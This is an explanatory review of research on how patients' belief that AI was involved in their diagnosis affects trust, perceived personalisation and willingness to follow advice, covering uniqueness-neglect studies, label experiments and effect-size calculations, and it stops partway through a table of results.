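# How patients judge AI involvement in their diagnosis: trust, perceived personalisation and decision quality

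## How a patient comes to think AI was involved, and what researchers measure

Doctors and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing range of clinical work. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) lists analysing X-ray images, screening for cancer, monitoring for sepsis, writing discharge notes and answering medical questions. Patients mostly receive the results through a doctor, as a diagnosis or advice, and often do not know that software contributed. Research on how patients judge AI involvement draws on psychology, studies of doctor–patient communication and older work on automation in cockpits and control rooms. Researchers want to know how believing that AI was involved affects patients' trust and their sense of being treated as individuals, and whether these reactions are related to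 the quality of the medical decision.

A woman with diabetes, for example, might go to an eye clinic for a routine check for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes can do to the retina. A technician photographs the back of her eye, and software marks several suspicious spots on the photograph. The ophthalmologist looks at the photograph and the marks, tells her that the disease has begun, and advises tighter control of her blood sugar and another visit in six months. What she learns about the software can shape what she believes about its part in the diagnosis. That belief can affect how far she trusts the doctor and feels that he looked at her own case, which can then affect what she does about his advice and, eventually, her eyesight.

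The patient may learn of the software from her doctor, which researchers call disclosure, however he words it. Disclosure is sometimes required by law. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a review of legal and ethical questions, cites Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and an Italian law of 2025 that requires it whenever AI plays a part in care. A clinic in Milan would therefore have to tell her, but Article 50(1) alone would not require a clinic in Munich to do so, because she deals only with the doctor.

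If nobody tells a patient that AI was involved, she may still guess from coloured outlines on the screen or a result that arrives within seconds. She may also never find out, which *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* describes as usual in imaging. Staff do not always know either. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 eye-care professionals in Germany, Austria and Switzerland for *Sociotechnical influences on the adoption and use of AI-enabled clinical decision support*, and four were unsure whether a tool they used regularly was based on AI.

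A patient can be wrong about whether AI was involved. She may credit the doctor with something the software found, or suspect that an ordinary image viewer uses AI. This matters for research because AI can affect her health in two ways. It can make the diagnosis more or less accurate, whether or not she knows about it. It can also change how she responds to the diagnosis, but only through what she believes about its involvement.

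*What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?* (Cox and Fritz, 2022), a guide to research on doctor–patient communication, sorts the outcomes of a consultation by how closely they follow from it. Proximal outcomes are the patient's immediate reactions, such as trust and satisfaction. Intermediate outcomes are behaviours, such as whether she mentions the blurred patch she noticed last month, takes her medication or comes back in six months. Distal outcomes are changes in her health, such as her sight, and so many other things influence them that the effect of a single conversation is hard to detect.

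The practical argument for studying trust is that it can affect patients' health. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, point out that patients who doubt a diagnosis may seek a second opinion, delay treatment or forgo it, and then even a very accurate system does not help them. Birkhäuer, Gaab and colleagues (2017), in *Trust in the health care professional and health outcome*, pooled 47 studies of whether patients who trust their clinicians have better outcomes, but such an association cannot show whether trust improves health or good health increases trust. Cox and Fritz describe a dispute between researchers who value good communication only for its effects on behaviour and health, and others who value it for its own sake. On the second view, a patient who leaves the clinic feeling she was treated impersonally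 has lost something even if the treatment saves her sight.

### What the software does

In the example, the software highlighted features of the image and the doctor interpreted the image. Schaffernak and colleagues, whose experiments use similar eye consultations, call this descriptive support. With diagnostic support, the software also proposes a preliminary diagnosis, which the doctor reviews before deciding. In both cases the decision can be called AI-assisted, because a clinician still makes it.

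Autonomous AI gives a diagnosis or advice without a clinician making the decision. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any specialty. The system, IDx-DR, detects diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, and no physician reviews the images at the point of care. It identifies people who need a specialist, so a doctor may well be involved later.

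AI can also draft text, such as a discharge note, a visit summary or a reply to a patient's question, which a clinician may edit and sign. The patient then reads sentences the AI wrote, possibly under her doctor's name, whereas in the eye clinic she hears only the doctor's conclusion.

Terms for AI involvement are not used uniformly, and "autonomous" causes the most confusion. The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that US doctors use for billing. Its *CPT Appendix S*, which the AMA's editorial panel revised in May 2026, sorts medical software by its output. Assistive software supplies clinically relevant data without a score, classification or conclusion. Augmentative software derives something new from the input, such as a risk score, and autonomous software interprets the data and draws conclusions by itself. The autonomous class has three levels. At Level I, a physician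 must still accept or reject the software's recommendation. At Level II, the clinician has a chance to stop an action before it happens, and at Level III, the software starts the action and the clinician may intervene. A program that proposes a diagnosis for the doctor to approve could therefore count as autonomous for billing but as "support" in a psychology experiment. Bracic and colleagues use "autonomous" in the narrower sense, for a tool that diagnoses retinopathy itself rather than advising an eye doctor.

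### Trust, satisfaction and willingness to follow advice

Trust in a doctor has a fairly settled meaning. *Measuring trust in one's physician* traces most accounts to Anderson and Dedrick, who defined it as a person's belief that the physician's words and actions are credible and reliable, and that the physician will act in the patient's best interest. *Assessment of Trust in Physician* adds the patient's optimistic acceptance of being vulnerable. This meaning fits machines less well, since software has no intentions towards anyone. Automation researchers define trust in a system as the attitude that it will help a person reach a goal under uncertainty. Some scholars avoid the word "trust" for machines. *Between map and maze* (Piehl, Janssen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 82 publications on health professionals and AI, reports the argument that a system cannot be trustworthy in a moral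 sense and that people can only rely on it.

A patient can also trust a particular decision more or less than she trusts the doctor or the software. The woman in the clinic might think highly of her ophthalmologist but doubt this diagnosis because she suspects he hurried past the software's marks. Researchers therefore ask about each kind of trust separately. Schaffernak and colleagues measured trust in the decision with statements such as "I trust the medical decisions made in this situation", and the provider's trustworthiness with eleven other statements, some of them about competence. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* shows one way to measure trust in the system. Participants said how far they would trust a recommendation from a physician, and then one from a computer. A result about one kind of trust may not hold for the others, and studies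 that report on "trust in AI" have often measured only one.

Satisfaction reflects how well a service met the patient's expectations. *As good as physicians*, a study of rural clinics in India, distinguishes it from trust because satisfaction looks back at what happened, while trust includes an expectation about what the doctor will do next. Our patient could be content with a short, friendly appointment and still not trust the clinic with an operation.

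Willingness to follow advice is closer to behaviour, but it is still only what people say they would do. Schaffernak and colleagues measured it with one question about how likely the person would be to follow the medical advice. People may say they would follow it for reasons other than trust, such as thinking it too risky to ignore a warning about their eyes. Choice of care is a separate measure. Bracic and colleagues showed people pairs of imagined clinic visits, all involving AI, and asked which visit they would choose and, separately, how far they would trust each diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 5.

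### Measuring perceived personalisation

Perceived personalisation is a patient's sense that a decision took account of her characteristics and circumstances. Researchers usually measure its absence, which they call "uniqueness neglect", a term from a theory about why people resist medical AI. A typical item, from Schaffernak and colleagues, is "This medical provider would not take my unique circumstances into account."

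Respondents rate three statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), with 4 as the midpoint, and a person's score is normally the average of the three ratings. Someone who answers 2, 3 and 4 scores 3, which means she mildly disagrees that the doctor overlooked her. High scores are bad here, unlike on the trust scales, so tables are easy to misread. Differences between groups are also differences between averages, so a gap of half a point could mean that everyone's score moved a little or that a minority's scores moved a lot.

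Other studies word the question as a worry. In *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare*, participants said how concerned they would be that a physician, or a computer, would not recognise the uniqueness of their condition when analysing their test results. A patient can agree that a provider would overlook her circumstances without being much concerned about it, so the two wordings may produce different answers. Neither measures whether the decision was fitted to the patient. She could find a doctor who warmly gave everyone the same advice more attentive than software that weighed her age, blood sugar and last three scans.

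### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the accuracy of the advice, so more trust is not always better. To check calibration, researchers need a measure of decision quality, meaning the accuracy of a diagnosis or the appropriateness of advice, that doesn't depend on the patient's opinion. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* also calls for an independent measure, because asking people whether their trust is well placed yields only their own assessment of it. In *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence*, a study of information for stroke survivors, participants rated how reliable and empathetic the answers seemed, and healthcare professionals also rated accuracy and completeness.

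The simplest way to compare the two is to ask whether the advice was right and whether the patient followed it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the terms for the possible results.

| | Patient follows the advice | Patient does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance: she misses care she needs |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: she acts on an error | Appropriate rejection |

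*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI in legal work, explains that two rates summarise such a table: how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Both are necessary. Suppose a clinic's advice is right for 90 patients in 100, and all 100 follow it. The first rate is 100% and 90 people do well, but the second rate is zero because none of the other 10 caught the wrong advice.

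Those patients' high trust matches a source that is usually right, so it is calibrated in the overall sense, but they cannot tell good advice from bad. Observing a single clinic cannot establish even overall calibration, because people who trust everybody would show the same high trust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes the usual test, which is to vary how trustworthy the tool is and see whether people's reliance on it changes.

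The table covers behaviour, but trust is an attitude, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) stresses that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. A patient may distrust a diagnosis and follow it anyway because she has no other doctor. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so that researchers could tell a change of mind from agreement. But a patient looking at her own retinal photograph usually has no answer to begin with. Bracic and colleagues note that patients probably cannot evaluate medical performance, and that their trust in clinicians is associated with perceived empathy and communication. A patient's trust can therefore probably follow accuracy only through information she can understand, such as a published error rate or the doctor's account of how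 he checked the result.

### Four kinds of study

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, blinded comparisons, surveys and studies of real care. In a vignette experiment, people read a description of a consultation and imagine themselves as the patient. Hillen, Visser and colleagues (2025) call these readers analogue patients in *Development of GROVE*, a reporting guideline for such work. Researchers randomly vary a detail between readers, such as whether the doctor used AI, so they can attribute a reliable difference in ratings to that detail, but the ratings are only proxies for real outcomes. In a blinded comparison, people rate answers from doctors and from AI without knowing which is which. This can show how good the answers seem, but not how a patient would react on learning who wrote them. Surveys record what people know, expect or remember, but cannot establish what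 happened in the consultation. Cox and Fritz, for example, describe cancer patients who reported that nobody had explained the reason for their tests. Without observing the consultations, no one can tell whether the doctors left out the explanation or the patients did not take it in. The same uncertainty applies when a patient says she never heard about AI. Studies of real care can follow people as far as attendance and health, usually with less control over other factors. The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, randomly assigned 275 patients whose eye images called for a referral to receive either immediate feedback from AI or later advice after a human had graded the images, and then measured who took up the referral. The groups differed in how soon they got an answer as well as in where it came from, so their attendance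 alone cannot show what they thought of AI.

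## Why AI care may seem less personal: the theory of uniqueness neglect and its tests

The best-known explanation of why patients might find AI care impersonal is uniqueness neglect, the concern that a machine will miss whatever is not typical about them. In *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) traced this concern to two common beliefs. People see themselves as unusual, and they think machines apply the same rules to every case. Someone who believes both will expect a machine to treat her as a typical patient.

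In the 1950s, long before AI reached clinics, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas. He imagined a formula that predicts from a man's habits whether he will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the man has just broken his leg can make a better prediction. A patient may similarly suspect that her case includes some unusual fact that a doctor would notice and software would miss. The woman at the eye clinic could be right, because software that analyses only photographs cannot take into account that she stopped taking her tablets last month. The theory, however, concerns what she expects, whether or not she is right.

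Uniqueness neglect is a more specific explanation than a general dislike of machines. If the theory is right, reluctance to use AI care should be strongest in people who feel most unusual, and it should weaken when something convinces a patient that the care fits her. Longoni and colleagues ran eleven studies (numbered 1 to 9, with study 3 in three parts), measuring the reluctance in the early ones and testing their explanation for it in the later ones.

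### How reluctant people were

In studies 1 to 4 an AI took the doctor's place, so the results concern autonomous AI. Each participant in study 1 heard about only one provider, either a human or an AI with the same record of accuracy, and those told about the AI were less likely to use it. In study 2, participants would pay more to switch from an AI to a comparable human than to switch the other way.

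In studies 3A to 3C, participants compared a human provider with a second provider, which was either another human or a computer. The second provider's record was equal to the first's, slightly better or much better. The task was to screen for skin cancer in 3A, judge the urgency of a possible emergency in 3B and implant a pacemaker in 3C. Participants rated their preference from 1 to 7, where 4 meant indifference. They favoured a better provider less strongly when it was a computer than when it was a human, which Longoni and colleagues described as lower sensitivity to performance.

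The computer scored lower than the human at each level of accuracy, but the statistical test showed no difference in how much their scores rose with accuracy. "Lower sensitivity" is therefore a slightly misleading name for this result, because it suggests that extra accuracy raised the computer's score by less.

Study 4 was a conjoint analysis, a market research method in which people choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways. Participants chose among three providers that varied in type (human or robotic), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost ($20, $40 or $60). Researchers can use such choices to estimate each feature's utility, meaning how strongly it attracts or deters people. The average utility was −29.78 for a robotic provider, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for cost. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute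 in a compensatory decision*, concluded that the type of provider mattered most, with accuracy a close second. That ranking depends on the options offered, though. Accuracy varied by only six percentage points, and it might well have come first if it had ranged from 60% to 95%.

Participants' preferences for provider type also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 52.23. If they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants would have preferred the robot.

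### Do people resist an AI that performs better?

The 2019 paper stated that participants resisted medical AI even when its performance was explicitly superior. The psychologists Pezzo and Beckstead disagreed. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (2020), they went back to studies 3A to 3C and checked which side of the midpoint the ratings fell on. The table gives the average preference when the computer had the better record, with the lower 95% confidence limit in brackets. Pezzo and Beckstead calculated the limits from the published averages and standard deviations, assuming equal group sizes.

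| Service | Computer slightly better | Computer much better |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening (3A) | 4.64 (4.07) | 5.97 (5.60) |
| Emergency triage (3B) | 4.75 (4.21) | 5.54 (5.07) |
| Pacemaker implant (3C) | 5.25 (4.81) | 5.48 (5.11) |

All six limits lie above 4, so on average people preferred the more accurate computer to the less accurate human. Accuracy also affected the ratings two to three times as much as the type of provider did.

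Much of the disagreement was about what counts as resistance. Suppose a patient can choose between a doctor who is right 80% of the time and a program that is right 90% of the time. She picks the program, but less eagerly than she would have picked an equally accurate doctor. Longoni and colleagues would count her reduced eagerness as resistance, while Pezzo and Beckstead would count her choice as acceptance.

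Longoni and colleagues replied that they had never claimed people always prefer a human, though they acknowledged that a few of their sentences might give that impression. They described the choice as compensatory, meaning a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. A patient might dislike the idea of an AI and still choose it because it is cheaper or more accurate. They also suggested that people might prefer an AI outright for a stigmatised condition, such as a sexually transmitted disease, or when meeting a provider could be dangerous, as during the COVID-19 pandemic.

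Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) replied again in *Algorithm aversion is too often presented as though it were non-compensatory*. They welcomed the clarification but noted that more than 25 articles had already cited the 2019 paper and that, to their knowledge, none had mentioned that the resistance appeared only when human and AI were equally accurate. At least two had cited it as evidence that people reject a more accurate AI. They also doubted that study 4 could settle the question, since each participant saw only 7 of the 18 possible combinations of provider, accuracy and cost. Its utilities can show how much accuracy would outweigh a preference for humans only if we assume that the effects of these features are additive.

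By then both sides agreed that accuracy can outweigh reluctance, but they left open whether patients believe an accuracy figure applies to them. As Pezzo and Beckstead noted, uniqueness neglect gives people a reason to doubt it. A patient may accept that a program is right for 90% of patients and still think her case is one of the other 10%. If so, publishing a better error rate would do less to persuade people who feel unusual than those who feel ordinary.

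A later and much larger experiment suggests that many people still prefer a specialist when told that AI is more accurate. Robertson, Woods and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis*, asked 2,675 US adults to imagine that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea and to choose between a specialist and a clinic where a machine did all the analysis. For some, the family doctor in the scenario added that studies had proved the AI more accurate than specialists, which raised the odds of choosing it by 48%. Overall, 47.1% of respondents chose the AI clinic, so an increase of that size implies that about half of those who heard the claim still chose the specialist. In earlier interviews with 24 patients in Tucson, Arizona, most preferred an oncologist to an AI laboratory that they knew to be more accurate.

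These results are compatible with the reanalysis, because the average rating can be above the midpoint even when a large minority of ratings are below it. Pezzo and Beckstead described the 2019 ratings correctly, but "patients prefer AI when it is better" is too strong as a general rule.

### Does the fear of being overlooked explain it?

Participants might avoid an AI for many reasons, so the researchers had to show that uniqueness neglect was responsible. They used two kinds of test, moderation and mediation.

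In study 5, Longoni and colleagues found that people's sense of uniqueness moderated their resistance to medical AI. Those who saw themselves as more unique resisted it more, as the theory predicts. But researchers cannot randomly assign a sense of uniqueness. People who feel more unique may also differ in other ways, such as how much they trust institutions, and some of these differences could produce the same pattern.

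Mediation means that one thing affects another through a third. Here, AI would raise a patient's concern about being overlooked, which would lower her willingness to use it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that replacing a doctor with an AI lowers willingness by 0.6 points and raises concern by 1 point. Suppose also that, among people with the same provider, willingness is 0.5 points lower for each extra point of concern. The effect through concern is then 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the 0.6 points, leaving 0.1 for other causes. In study 6, Longoni and colleagues found that uniqueness neglect mediated the resistance to AI.

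The link between concern and willingness is the weak step, because the experimenters decided who got the AI but not who became concerned. A participant who disliked the AI for another reason might agree, when asked, that it would overlook her circumstances, because that sounds like a good reason. A mediation analysis cannot easily distinguish this from a concern that came before the dislike.

Survey evidence from Denmark and France fits the theory less well. *Drivers and social implications of Artificial Intelligence adoption in healthcare* reports a spring 2020 survey that asked more than 1,000 people about a possible COVID-19 diagnosis. About nine in ten chose a physician over an AI. Yet on a scale from 0 to 1, concern about being overlooked averaged 0.52 for the AI and 0.47 for the physician in Denmark, and 0.70 and 0.69 in France. Concern about the AI did not reliably predict who rejected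 it, but people's odds of choosing the AI were 44% higher for each standard deviation of extra concern that a physician would overlook them.

The analysis found no link between concern about AI and choice, but this is not strong evidence against the theory because the analysis held trust in the AI constant. If people who expect the AI to overlook them trust it less, and reject it for that reason, holding trust constant hides the effect. The near-equal averages are harder to reconcile with the theory. Nine in ten people preferred the physician, but on average they expected the AI to overlook them barely more than the physician would.

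### When the reluctance disappeared

Studies 7 to 9 are better evidence because the researchers varied the circumstances experimentally. In study 7 they described the AI's care as personalised, and the reluctance disappeared. In study 8 it disappeared when participants considered care for someone else. In study 9 the AI only supported a doctor, who made the decision, and participants were equally willing to accept this and care from a doctor alone.

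The personalisation result fits the theory most closely. Describing care as personalised addresses the fear of being treated as a standard case, without indicating who is responsible for the care or how pleasant the visit will be. The result for other people's care also fits, because people who think they are unusual may not think the same of others. But people may also worry less about any provider when their own health is not at stake.

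Study 9 is the most relevant to ordinary clinics, where a doctor usually decides, but it reveals the least about the cause. A doctor might reassure patients because he can notice what is particular to them, or equally because he can catch errors, can take the blame, or is someone they can talk to. Bonezzi's practical advice did not depend on which explanation is right. In a summary by NYU Stern, his business school, he recommended having physicians verify and endorse an AI's recommendations.

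Later work only partly supports these remedies. In a Dutch survey reported in European Medical Journal's *AI Skin Cancer Detection Apps Gain Value with Dermatologist Input*, people would pay more for an AI skin check if a dermatologist took part remotely, but they would pay the most for an in-person appointment, a median of €50. Schaffernak and colleagues, who tested uniqueness neglect in AI-assisted consultations in 2026, say that earlier vignette experiments on AI that supports a doctor had inconsistent results.

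Robertson and colleagues included versions of both remedies in their experiment. Some respondents read that the AI would use 36 measurements to create a plan "just for you". Their odds of choosing the AI clinic were 11% higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Others read that a trained counsellor at the clinic would interview them for 45 minutes about their lifestyle, values and goals, and their odds were 27% higher. The margins of error overlap, so the experiment does not establish that the interview worked better. It does cast doubt on whether calling an AI personalised is generally enough to remove reluctance. Some respondents may also have simply liked the prospect of meeting a human counsellor.

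The remaining remedy, a promise from the family doctor to explain the results and work them into his own opinion, did not detectably increase respondents' likelihood of choosing the AI clinic. Robertson and colleagues called this their most surprising result. It may have happened because the doctor made the same promise about results from either clinic, which gave people no particular reason to prefer the AI. Study 9 tested something different, because there the doctor's presence changed the AI's role.

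Patients can also like being treated the same as everybody else. Lehigh University describes research in which participants who had been thinking about bias in human healthcare valued an AI's apparent objectivity more and resisted medical AI less, though they still preferred human care overall. A patient who expects a doctor to stereotype her may welcome a machine that applies one rule to all, though under the theory of uniqueness neglect she would see this as a fault. The effect may depend on how people come to think about bias, because assuring participants that the AI was free of racial bias made no clear difference in the experiment by Robertson and colleagues.

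### Not understanding how the AI decides

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021) proposed another cause in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*. They argued that people avoid medical algorithms partly because they feel that they don't understand them, while wrongly believing that they understand doctors' decisions.

The five experiments had 2,699 participants in total. In the first, people rated how well they understood how a doctor or an algorithm examines skin scans for cancer. They then had to write down the steps, which can expose gaps in understanding, and rate their understanding again. Ratings for the doctor fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale, while ratings for the algorithm, which had started lower, hardly changed. People had overestimated their understanding of the doctor's reasoning more than that of the algorithm's.

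In further experiments, some participants saw a simple picture of the diagnostic process before saying how likely they were to use the service. For the algorithm, the picture showed software comparing a photograph of a mole with libraries of harmless and cancerous moles. Seeing the picture reduced the difference in willingness to use the doctor and the algorithm from 0.57 points to almost nothing in one experiment, and from 1.08 to 0.58 in another. In the second, people who saw the picture felt that they understood the algorithm nearly as well as the doctor, but more than half of the reluctance remained. Lack of understanding can therefore explain only part of the reluctance, and uniqueness neglect may explain another part.

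The researchers also placed Google advertisements for an app that checks moles for skin cancer. One version stated only that the algorithm checks for cancerous moles, while the other added that it compares their shape, size and colour with those of cancerous ones. Across 14,013 displays, people clicked on the plain version 3.29% of the time and the explanatory version 6.36%. This measured the behaviour of people searching the internet rather than volunteers' responses to an imagined clinic, but someone curious enough to click on an advertisement for the app may still not accept its verdict.

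The explanation in the picture had nothing to do with personal circumstances. If anything, it confirmed that the algorithm compares everyone's moles with the same libraries. It still increased willingness, which is hard to explain if uniqueness neglect is the only cause.

### Being remembered by a machine

If patients fear that an AI will overlook what makes them unique, an AI that remembers them should reassure them. S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, and his colleagues tested this idea. One of them told Penn State that they had thought a machine's ability to retain information might "solve this uniqueness problem".

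In *Do You Feel Special When an AI Doctor Remembers You?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), 212 people chatted with an online doctor twice, about ten days apart, about their risk of COVID-19. The doctor was introduced as a human, an AI or a human with an AI assistant, but all three were scripted chatbots. At the second visit, the doctor addressed half of the participants by name and recalled whether they had heart disease and how often they washed their hands. It asked the other half for this information again.

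Participants whom the doctor remembered scored 5.59 out of 7 on feeling treated as individuals, against 3.83 for the rest. But being remembered seemed to make people more willing to follow the advice of a human or AI-assisted doctor and less willing to follow an AI's advice. Sundar's explanation was that recognition by an AI seems intrusive.

The evidence for this reversal is weak. When the researchers compared people by the doctor they had been assigned, the pattern was not statistically significant (p = 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05). The disguise had also failed, since 54 of the 69 people with the "human" doctor thought they had talked to an AI, perhaps because every reply arrived after two seconds. The researchers therefore also compared people by the kind of doctor they believed they had talked to. The pattern was then significant (p = 0.036), but the pattern for intrusiveness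 was well within the range of chance. These beliefs were also not randomly assigned. Someone who found the conversation stiff might for that reason both think the doctor was an AI and ignore the advice.

*When an AI Doctor Gets Personal* (2024), by several of the same researchers, followed this up by distinguishing medical details from social ones, such as a patient's job or hobbies. According to Penn State's *Personal info and privacy control may be key to better visits*, 382 people had two chats about diet, sleep and mental health, and in the second the doctor either recalled these details or asked for them again. Half of the participants could also decide whether the platform kept their information. People were more satisfied with an AI doctor that remembered social details, apparently because they thought it had made more effort, but only if they had this control over their data. People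 felt close to a human or AI-assisted doctor even without remembered social details or control over their data.

Remembering a patient's hobby does not make her diagnosis more accurate, and the doctor gave similar advice at both visits. Sundar's group therefore came closer to studying whether people want a machine to know them at all, whereas Longoni and colleagues studied whether people expect an AI to consider their particular medical characteristics.

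### What the explanations imply for disclosure

These explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different outcomes when a doctor tells a patient that AI was involved in her care.

| Explanation | Likely effect of disclosure | What the doctor could add |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness neglect | Little change if the doctor clearly made the decision; less trust if the AI seems to have made it, especially among patients who feel unusual | That he, or the software, considered her particular circumstances |
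| Illusion of understanding | Less trust if the software's part is obscure, whether or not she feels unusual | A short account of how the software works |
| Discomfort at being known by a machine | Depends on how much the software seems to know about her | A choice about what the clinic keeps |

Different accounts can therefore predict opposite effects from the same explanation. For example, the ophthalmologist might tell his patient that the software compared her photograph with thousands of others. According to Cadario and colleagues, this should reassure her by giving her some idea of how the software works. According to the theory of uniqueness neglect, it could worry her by confirming that the software assesses her by what is usual in other people. If he tells her instead that the software used her age, her blood sugar and her last three scans, uniqueness neglect should diminish, but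 she may wonder what other information it has about her. None of these researchers compared such explanations in a single experiment, and most of their evidence comes from AI that replaces the doctor.

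## Experiments that change only the label on the same advice or doctor

Replacing a doctor with a machine changes several things about a patient's care at once, so some vignette experiments keep the care the same and change only what people read about its source. For example, everyone might read about the same eye clinic appointment, with the same photograph, diagnosis and advice, while a random half also read that software had marked the photograph. Any effect of that extra sentence on their ratings is a label effect.

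Because the advice is identical, people cannot be reacting to a difference in its quality. Their reaction can still be reasonable, because patients can rarely check a diagnosis themselves, and someone who believes that doctors who use AI make more mistakes has a reason to trust them less. These experiments measure how much the label affects people's judgements but do not show how much it should affect them.

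### The same answers with three labels

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, applied this design to written advice. Participants read four short exchanges from a fictional health platform, each with one question and one reply, about giving up smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. Everyone read the same replies, but the researchers attributed them to a doctor, an AI, or a human and an AI together. Only the third label was true, because ChatGPT 3.5 had drafted the replies and a doctor had edited and checked them.

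In the first experiment, 1,050 people of about 60 nationalities rated the replies. Replies labelled "human" scored higher than those labelled "AI", by 0.28 standard deviations for reliability and 0.27 for empathy. These differences were small compared with the ordinary variation between people's ratings, which the standard deviation measures. Replies labelled "human + AI" scored no higher than those labelled "AI". A second experiment, with 1,230 people representative of the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity, showed the same pattern. Both labels that mentioned AI also lowered people's willingness to follow the advice, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

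The label made no difference to how easy people found the replies to understand, so they were not simply rating replies labelled as AI lower on everything. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) varied the true author as well as the label. It also found that people trusted text more when it was labelled as human, although they trusted the text actually written by AI more.

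The result for "human + AI" seems to contradict Longoni and colleagues, whose participants accepted an AI that supported a doctor as readily as a doctor alone, but the doctor's role differed between the two studies. In the earlier study, the doctor made the decision. In the second experiment by Reis and colleagues, the label described a chatbot whose answers a doctor reviewed and could revise. Reis and colleagues concluded that the bias persists even when physicians supervise the AI. Their evidence supports this for a doctor who checks an AI's text, but is weaker for a doctor who consults software before deciding.

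At the end of the second experiment, participants could save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the replies. Similar shares did so after reading replies labelled "AI" (18.5%) and "human" (19.3%). The share was slightly higher for "human + AI" replies (22.9%), but that difference could be due to chance. People may be curious about a tool even if they would hesitate to follow its advice. But with 410 people in each group, the margin of error on these differences is more than five percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest loss of interest.

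### Advertisements for doctors

The same researchers then labelled the doctor instead of the advice. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2025), 1,276 US adults looked at invented advertisements for family doctors. One group saw an advertisement that did not mention AI. The other groups read that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

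| | AI not mentioned | Administrative AI | Diagnostic AI | Therapeutic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every mention of AI lowered every rating, and the differences between the three uses were small enough to be chance. People found the doctor less trustworthy even when the AI was administrative. Uniqueness neglect can hardly explain this, because software that arranges appointments or handles paperwork makes no medical judgement, so patients have little reason to fear that it will overlook what is unusual about their illness. They may have seen the mention of AI as a sign of something else about the doctor, such as a preference for efficiency over time with patients, but the study did not ask for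 their reasons.

### What a difference of this size means

The average trustworthiness rating was 3.88 when the advertisement did not mention AI and 3.62 when it mentioned diagnostic AI, a difference of 0.26 points. Whether this is large depends on how much individual ratings vary. We can work out their standard deviation from the published confidence intervals.

There were about 319 people in each group. For diagnostic AI, the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.52 to 3.72, or 0.10 on either side of the average. That distance is 1.96 standard errors, and a standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people:

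- standard error = 0.10 ÷ 1.96 ≈ 0.051
- standard deviation = 0.051 × √319 ≈ 0.91

The same steps give a standard deviation of about 0.77 for the group whose advertisement did not mention AI. The combined standard deviation is about 0.85, and dividing the 0.26 difference in trust by it gives about 0.31. Reis and colleagues reported 0.30, and the gap is due to rounding. Mentioning diagnostic AI therefore lowered trust by a little under a third of a standard deviation.

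Which advertisement a person saw has only a weak influence on how much she trusts the doctor. If we pick one person at random from each group, and the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the person who read nothing about AI will be the more trusting of the two about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

The number of patients a clinic would lose depends on how much trust people need before they book. If half of those who see the plain advertisement trust the doctor enough to book, a drop in trust of 0.3 standard deviations would reduce this to about 38%, or 120 fewer patients for every thousand readers. If 95% would book after seeing the plain advertisement, because they have few alternatives or need little persuading, the same drop would reduce the share only to about 91%, or 40 fewer patients per thousand. These examples concern people choosing a stranger from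 an advertisement. Existing patients have other reasons to trust their doctor, so we cannot predict from these figures how many of them would leave.

### Larger penalties

Some experiments found larger effects, partly because their comparison descriptions did more than leave AI unmentioned. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, Chen and Cui (2025) asked 1,762 US adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and thinking of seeing "Doctor M", a doctor of average experience and expertise. The descriptions differed only in what they said about AI, and they gave ChatGPT as the example. People then rated how likely they were to seek the doctor's help, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

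| Description of Doctor M | Average intention to seek help |
|---|---|
| Does not use AI at all | 0.63 |
| AI not mentioned | 0.50 |
| Uses AI moderately | 0.34 |
| Uses AI extensively | 0.30 |

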